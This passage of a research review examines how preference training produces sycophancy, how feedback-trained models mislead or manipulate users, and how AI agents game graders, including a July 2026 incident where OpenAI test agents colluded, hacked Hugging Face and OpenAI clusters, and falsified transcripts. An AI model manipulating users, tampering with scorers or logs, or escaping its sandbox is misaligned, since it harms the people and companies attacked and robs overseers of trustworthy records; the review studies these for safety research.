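Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how much was there beforehand. They used three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage of training: the base model, which has only learned to continue text, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, and then the model after preference training. All three developers used methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. (The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.)

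Yang and colleagues ran three tests at each stage. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question after a rebuttal. An opinion test counts how often it sides with the user's stated views, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT looks at personal advice and counts responses that, for instance, validate the user or avoid direct guidance. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

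| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Change in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
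| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

In every row, the fine-tuned checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. The largest late increase in the study was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose another 11.7 points during a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked automatically.

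The 92% figure slightly overstates the case, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50% on the opinion test. After fine-tuning, Tülu 3 already had 83% of the excess over 50% that it would show after preference training, so preference training added a smaller but noticeable part.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each model's internal activity, they found a direction they could adjust to make its answers more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three models. But fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning sets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not retrain the models without those datasets.

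They acknowledge a further complication. Larger language models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so a small model that imitates them could pick up a habit that originally came from human approval. The habit would then first appear in the small model's checkpoints during fine-tuning.

#### A different result on the same model

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, also studied OLMo 3 and found a big increase at the preference stage. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected with one of 11 short replies, such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. For Tülu 3, the rate fell slightly.

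Human raters did not cause OLMo 3's increase. About half of its preference pairs took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. On the same questions, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels.

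The preferred answers in these pairs didn't agree with users any more often than the rejected ones, and hardly any conversation in the data contained a factual objection. The preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe therefore can't explain this result. Training seems to have passed on a difference between the two models that wrote the answers, through faint traces spread across the whole dataset. Filtering out 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Preference training can therefore make a model agree with users more even when the training data reflects no human preference for agreement.

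#### Two kinds of sycophancy

A third comparison suggests why such studies disagree. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. They distinguished between a model following a claim that appears alongside the question and a model giving up its answer after the user objects. Other studies often combine the two.

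For the first, they measured how far a user's claim moved the model as well as whether its answer changed. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 3 units of log-odds, and the user's claim moves it 2 units towards the wrong one. Its answer stays the same, but it would have changed if the lead had been only 1 unit. Later training multiplied models' typical lead by between 2 and 20. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if the user's claim moves it just as far.

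Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a poor record. Later training mostly kept this order. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while every later checkpoint, starting with the fine-tuned one, abandoned them more often than its base model did. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage, while in the Tülu 3 family it was highest after fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it.

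The choice of test could also explain why OLMo 3's score on SycEval changed by only 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' study. Their rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to arguments with citations, and already succeeded about 60% of the time against the fine-tuned model. Blank and colleagues' short objections succeeded only 12% of the time at that stage, which left more room for an increase.

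These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues proved that agreement grows if the reward favours it, but their own measurements suggest that it often doesn't. If training increases sycophancy on a third of questions and reduces it on the rest, the average change could easily be close to the small one that Yang and colleagues found. The stage-by-stage measurements do contradict the common belief that most sycophancy begins in preference training, at least in these models. They can't show where most of it begins in the largest commercial assistants, because the main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and companies rarely release their intermediate checkpoints. None of the three studies examined a model whose training rewarded the approval of its own users.

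### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did train on that kind of approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

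OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

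A modest change in weighting could do this, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off an answer that wrongly agrees, while the thumbs signal adds two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, wrong agreement loses 0.4 points overall. If its weight falls to 60%, with both signals unchanged, wrong agreement gains 0.2. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, with λ = 4 and 30% initial agreement, the first weighting reduces agreement to 8% and the second raises it to 49%.

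The thumbs signal also comes from the person who asked the question, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most bias. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports results from training the model without the new signal. The episode is good evidence that a widely used model became more sycophantic after an update that rewarded user approval, but weaker evidence of how much of the change that reward caused.

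Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small share of users, comparing versions partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

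The user trial could not have been an independent check, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. The expert testers were more independent, but they had no figures to compare with the trial's results.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some updates early. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures approval from the same users.

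The company had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar by placing a short profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tried, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The experiment involved no training, so a developer who corrects the reward may still have to deal with the effect of giving the model information about the user.

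## Can a model change its raters, and not only suit them?

A rater who always prefers agreement is flawed but steady, and a model that learns to suit this preference does not change the rater. Most people are less steady because they remember earlier answers, form beliefs from them and sometimes come to want different things. Their feedback, like the warm resistor's, depends on what came before, so an answer given today can affect the score of a different answer next week.

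Suppose the coding assistant has left the large discounts wrong but explains its work so confidently that a hurried user approves it. The user has misjudged one answer, and running the program on a large order would expose the mistake. If the explanation also convinces the user that large discounts are supposed to work this way, the user will approve every later program with the same fault until someone corrects that belief. If the assistant instead persuades the user to stop caring whether large discounts are right, it has changed what the user wants, and showing the user a wrong total would no longer change the rating.

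### Errors on a single answer

Raters who see only part of a system's work are easy to mislead. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, proves that under certain conditions, RLHF with such raters always produces a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has this effect on real people. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. They judged outputs from before and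 after RLHF without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Increase |
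|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Wen and colleagues report that false approvals rose by 24.1% and 18.3% in the two tasks, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both. The models' accuracy barely improved.

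After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. The evaluators were still careful, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests.

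#### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect may come from faults in the setup. Training cut each story to 482 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, although the average passage had about 5,000. In a check they ran with GPT-4o, the model classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

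The critics first reproduced the original pattern for the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they then supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The newer model learned little beyond guessing when they cut the stories again. In the programming task, the setup had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. A later note on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that an AI model also found truncated inputs in the original code, and possible training bugs that the note's writer had not checked.

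Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, since human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other aids, and that the paper had not mentioned the restriction.

The finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands, because the human evaluators had the passage. But the criticism changes the likely explanation. If a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model training it cannot recognise that answer, the model has little to learn except how to persuade. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that the effect disappears. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

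Even taken at face value, these are errors on single answers. Wen and colleagues did not measure whether approving a bad argument changed how an evaluator judged the next one.

### Simulated users who can be swayed

Chatbot users may act on the answers they rate, whereas paid raters usually only judge them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns when training rewards it for a thumbs-up from users. Using real users would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so other language models simulated them. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and training made it more likely to respond as it had in the conversations they liked. The updated model was then used in the next round. Most runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

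| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | An apparently successful booking, when the booking tool had in fact failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
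| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The false booking exploits what the user cannot see, so it causes an error on one answer. Political agreement suits an opinion the user already has. Action advice comes closest to changing the evaluator, because the model influences what an undecided user does, and the result affects the user's later rating.

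The researchers then made only some therapy users susceptible. A short description of each user included a hint about whether the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. Other differences in the descriptions also led to targeting, so it did not depend on the word "gullible" or anything like it.

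Such a small group can matter because the model can treat its members differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Sound advice scores 1 with ordinary users and −1 with susceptible ones, and harmful encouragement scores the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement averages −0.96. A model that can tell the users apart can give each group the response it rates highly and average 1. That raises the average by only 0.04, which a developer might not notice, but it raises the score in each conversation with a susceptible user by 2. This is harder to do with paid raters because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

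#### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but even when it made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. When 2% of users were susceptible, the harmful model scored no differently from the original on those tests, even without the added safety data.

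They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in booking assistance it led the model to a subtler tactic. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, the model began discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users might never suspect this, whereas they would eventually discover a missing ticket.

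#### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment shows that this kind of training can find and exploit such users if they exist and the model can recognise them, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, or how they would feel about it a month later. The researchers call the action-advice setup unrealistic because it assumes that users who take the harmful step enjoy the result. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, so no user had time to become attached to the chatbot or learn to distrust it. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes manipulation worse.

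### What agreement does to people's beliefs

Experiments with people can test whether a model's agreement with someone changes that person's judgment and also earns the model a better rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

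In three experiments, 2,405 people read an AI's responses or chatted with it, and the AI either endorsed what they had done in a conflict or criticised it. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. Those who talked to the agreeable AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

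In another experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but agreement affected both groups' judgment about equally. A "written by AI" label would therefore offer little protection.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The participants were all in the United States, and the experiments measured people's intentions after a single session. The experiments show that the same answer can worsen a person's judgment and raise the rating they give it, but not that the change in judgment affects their later ratings.

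#### Why true examples can mislead

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how a chatbot's agreement could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. When a person states a hypothesis, the chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit it. The person takes these for a fair sample of the world and becomes more confident in the hypothesis.

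Suppose a person has to guess a rule about sets of three numbers. There are twenty possible sets of even numbers, and in five of them the numbers go up by two. The person thinks it equally likely that the rule allows all twenty sets or only those five. An example such as 8-10-12 has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by four. This raises the narrow rule's probability from 50% to 80%, and a second such example raises it to 94%.

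If the broad rule is true and the examples are random, each has a 75% chance of ruling out the narrow hypothesis. But if the person suggests the narrow hypothesis to a chatbot and the chatbot picks examples to match, none of them will rule it out.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that one round of this leaves a population's average belief unchanged. Suppose half the people suggest the narrow hypothesis and half the broad one. After one matching example, the first group gives the narrow hypothesis a probability of 80%. In the second group, a quarter see an example that happens to go up by two and also reach 80%, while the rest drop to zero, so the group averages 20%. The average across both groups is still 50%, although nearly everyone is now more certain.

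In a test of this, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule over three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
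| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm, and its users found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples. In the confirming group, every example was supposed to satisfy the true rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors.

Batista and Griffiths caution that the task was abstract and had low stakes. It typically took under six minutes. In the random group, 16% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, which makes the size of the drop less certain. The experiment also does not show that training on approval taught the chatbot to choose examples this way. The chatbot may have interpreted a stated guess as a request to verify it.

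### Raters also drift by themselves

A developer who notices that raters have become more lenient cannot assume that the model caused it, because people's judgment also changes as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows workers who each labelled 200 photographs in one session. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The photographs did not change in response to the labels, so they could not have caused these shifts in the way a model might. These workers are not typical, because the researchers picked them for their changes in accuracy.

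Judgments of taste can shift too. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two people marked which examples they found annoying. One person marked examples at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate jumped between two batches labelled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026, but was flat within each batch.

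Averaging over many raters largely removes the effect of random lapses in attention, but not a shift in one direction. If raters work under the same conditions, hiring more of them would only measure the shifted preference more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained stress might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. In one of its illustrations, stress affects a fifth of all comparisons and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer. An even contest then becomes 53% to 47%, which gives the comforting answer an advantage of 0.12 points in the reward model. Training on that advantage would multiply the odds of a comforting answer by about 3.3 if the penalty that keeps the model near its starting behaviour has a strength of 0.1 in the paper's formula,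 and by about 1.13 if the strength is 1.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The strain has been documented mostly in content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that it has altered preference ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does list annotator drift among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

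These checks can show that raters have changed, but not why. To find out whether a model caused the change, a developer could assign some raters to its answers and others to a different model's for the same few weeks, then have both groups judge the same set of old answers. Fatigue and strain should affect both groups about equally. Cheng's and Batista's experiments controlled for such effects by assigning people to chatbots at random, but they covered minutes, not weeks.

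### Whose preferences should count?

Once a model has changed what someone wants, the accurate rating is no longer obvious. The corrupt-feedback model compares the observed rating with a true one, d, but the person would give different values of d before and after the change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Instead of the single reward function that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes, their model has one for each state of mind the person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

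In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories at first and scores the first one −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each further one +100. Doing nothing, which we can count as 0, returns him to his original outlook. Over ten steps of conspiracy theories, the scores Bob gives at the time add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The original Bob would give the same ten steps a total of −1,000, and the converted Bob would give them +1,000.

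A system that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. The effect is stronger if Bob gives his rating at the end, because he has already been converted by then, and converting him is worthwhile even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues point out that RLHF for language models resembles the second case, because people rate an answer after reading it.

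They compared eight ways of defining what an aligned system should maximise:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system gains by manipulating the person, even in one step |
| The person at the start | The system may prevent a change of mind that the person would later value |
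| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their preferences to develop as they would have without it | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| The person now, with no regard for later steps | The system may use clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
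| One version of the person that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the version, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Each definition either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system can hardly act. A system that relies on what a person wants at the start can still have a reason to change that person, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his present ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

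These failures occur in small invented examples, which show what each definition allows but not how often it would cause trouble in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change. Real developers would have to learn this from data, so they would face the same choice with less information.

### Teaching also changes people

A good teacher changes pupils' beliefs and often their interests, and people go to therapists to change. A model that could not influence anyone would be useless as a teacher or therapist.

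The size of the change does not distinguish teaching from manipulation. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, random examples moved people's confidence about ten times as far as the ordinary chatbot did, and left many more of them with the right answer. The pattern of scores does not distinguish them either. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first lesson but loves the rest. His scores are the same as with the conspiracy theories, but many people would call this a success. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a situation sometimes cannot settle which influence is acceptable.

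More time and information can show whether a rater was wrong to approve an answer. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from people who had no time limit, and an approval they would overturn was a mistake. A rater's changed beliefs can be tested in a similar way if someone can check them against facts that the model did not select. A pupil who has learned arithmetic can solve problems the teacher never showed, but a user who has seen only confirming examples is likely to get a random one wrong.

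There is no standard answer to whether a change in someone's wants is good, but it helps to know whether the person wanted to change. Someone who signs up for piano lessons has asked to be influenced, while Bob never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions score the system's actions and not the change from one state of mind to another. They propose extending the model to include these changes. Asking people beforehand would be safer than asking afterwards, when Bob would approve of his new beliefs, though a system in long contact with someone could influence the earlier wish too.

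Their strictest definition requires every version of the person to find the result at least as good as doing nothing. It would rule out the conspiracy theories and also the piano lessons, because the original Bob objects to both. A developer who wants to allow the lessons has to judge this kind of influence acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that such judgments can be good enough, since people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

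## What have AI agents done to their tests, graders and logs?

It is easier to tell whether a system has done damage when it changes tests, graders and logs than when it changes what a person wants, because the developer knows what tests, graders and logs are supposed to do. In 2024, researchers had to design special training to get a language model to tamper with its reward, and even then it rarely did. By July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI were working together on ways to deceive the program that scored them.

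### Early evidence

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, asked whether a model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. The first task rewarded it for agreeing with users' political views, and later ones for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested the model on a final task that it had never trained on, giving it a simulated copy of its own training code, including the file that calculated its reward.

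After the full curriculum, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop exploiting the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The curriculum exaggerated the incentives by rewarding exploitation at every stage. In ordinary training, probably only a small share of tasks can be exploited. The experiment therefore shows that a habit of flattery can develop into tampering, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

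A year later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported similar conduct in models that had not been through any such curriculum. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes models that changed tests or scoring code, or found an existing answer and copied it. OpenAI's o3 did this kind of thing in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks and in about 30% on another. METR suspected that the second figure was higher because those tasks let the model see the whole scoring program. In one of those tasks, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. It returned an answer that the scoring program had already calculated, which is gaming, and also interfered with the timing of its own run, which is tampering. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a solution matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

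### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

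The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures skill at breaking into software. Each task specifies a program and a weakness in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. OpenAI ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most or all of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

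#### Tasks with no solution

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is serious enough to let anyone in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the weakness named in the task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's figure may be lower partly because its scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it.

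Those 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

#### A check that did not exist

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents took only four hours to find a cheat that worked for every task. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags.

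OpenAI's scorer required only a correct flag. But agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not included that check, yet the agents spent days trying to get around it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this did not improve their scores.

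This complicates the use of causal influence diagrams. An accurate diagram of OpenAI's set-up would have no path from an agent's transcript to its score, so an analyst would correctly conclude that agents had nothing to gain by falsifying transcripts. But that conclusion would not have predicted what the agents did, because they acted on mistaken beliefs about the scorer. A developer who removes an incentive may also have to make sure the agents know it is gone.

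The agents pursued three main projects:

| What they tried to change | What METR found they had achieved by 13 July |
|---|---|
| The programs they had to break into | They built easier versions, but METR never saw one take the place of an original |
| The scorer | They gathered information about it, but found no general way to deceive it |
| Their transcripts | They falsified some new entries, but METR saw no sign that they had removed old ones |

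Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, unless it had already given up on its task. Many of the volunteers had given up because they had seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them, and other agents used this to recruit them. METR also noticed a general inclination to help other agents, which may have come from OpenAI's training in teamwork.

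#### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Agents attacked Hugging Face to look for any records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

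Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had been looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded in August that learning to trick the scorer had mattered more, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Greenblatt says that tricking the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. In its August summary, OpenAI still called the search for solutions "a primary driver", but it also said that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the correct flag, which is hard to explain if they only wanted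 answers. The motive matters because copying an answer would be gaming, while studying the scorer in order to deceive it is preparation for tampering.

#### Falsified transcripts

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified part of the record. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one action while they carried out another. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded the result as "SPOOFTEST".

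Far more agents, at least 20%, clearly expressed a wish to tamper with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. Some deleted the logs inside their own sandboxes, even though they had correctly worked out that those logs were not the authoritative record. Whenever the investigators saw agents give a reason for altering transcripts, the reason was to trick the automatic scorer. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

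The 7% applies only to agents that had found the message board, because OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts on that basis. The figure excludes most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched. Among the agents it includes, the true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR came across falsified entries that its search had missed.

OpenAI's technical report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Yet METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

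#### What the investigators could not establish

METR's investigation focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details from the published report, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note saying so. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether companies would invite outside investigators again when making some judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

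The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have. The broad sequence of events is secure, because it rests on messages as well as transcripts and OpenAI's account largely agrees. The finding that all the falsification was small is less secure, because more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

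#### 19 July

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and the attacks continued after the week METR studied. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator access on 19 July to the cluster that supported the sandboxes. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In the ExploitGym environment, an agent took control of the machine that held its own challenge. It then replaced the connections to that challenge with ones it controlled, and other agents were using those connections too.

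About half an hour later, an agent solved a challenge in the intended way, by exploiting a real weakness in the target program. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs. A later OpenAI statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), describes five agents that built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

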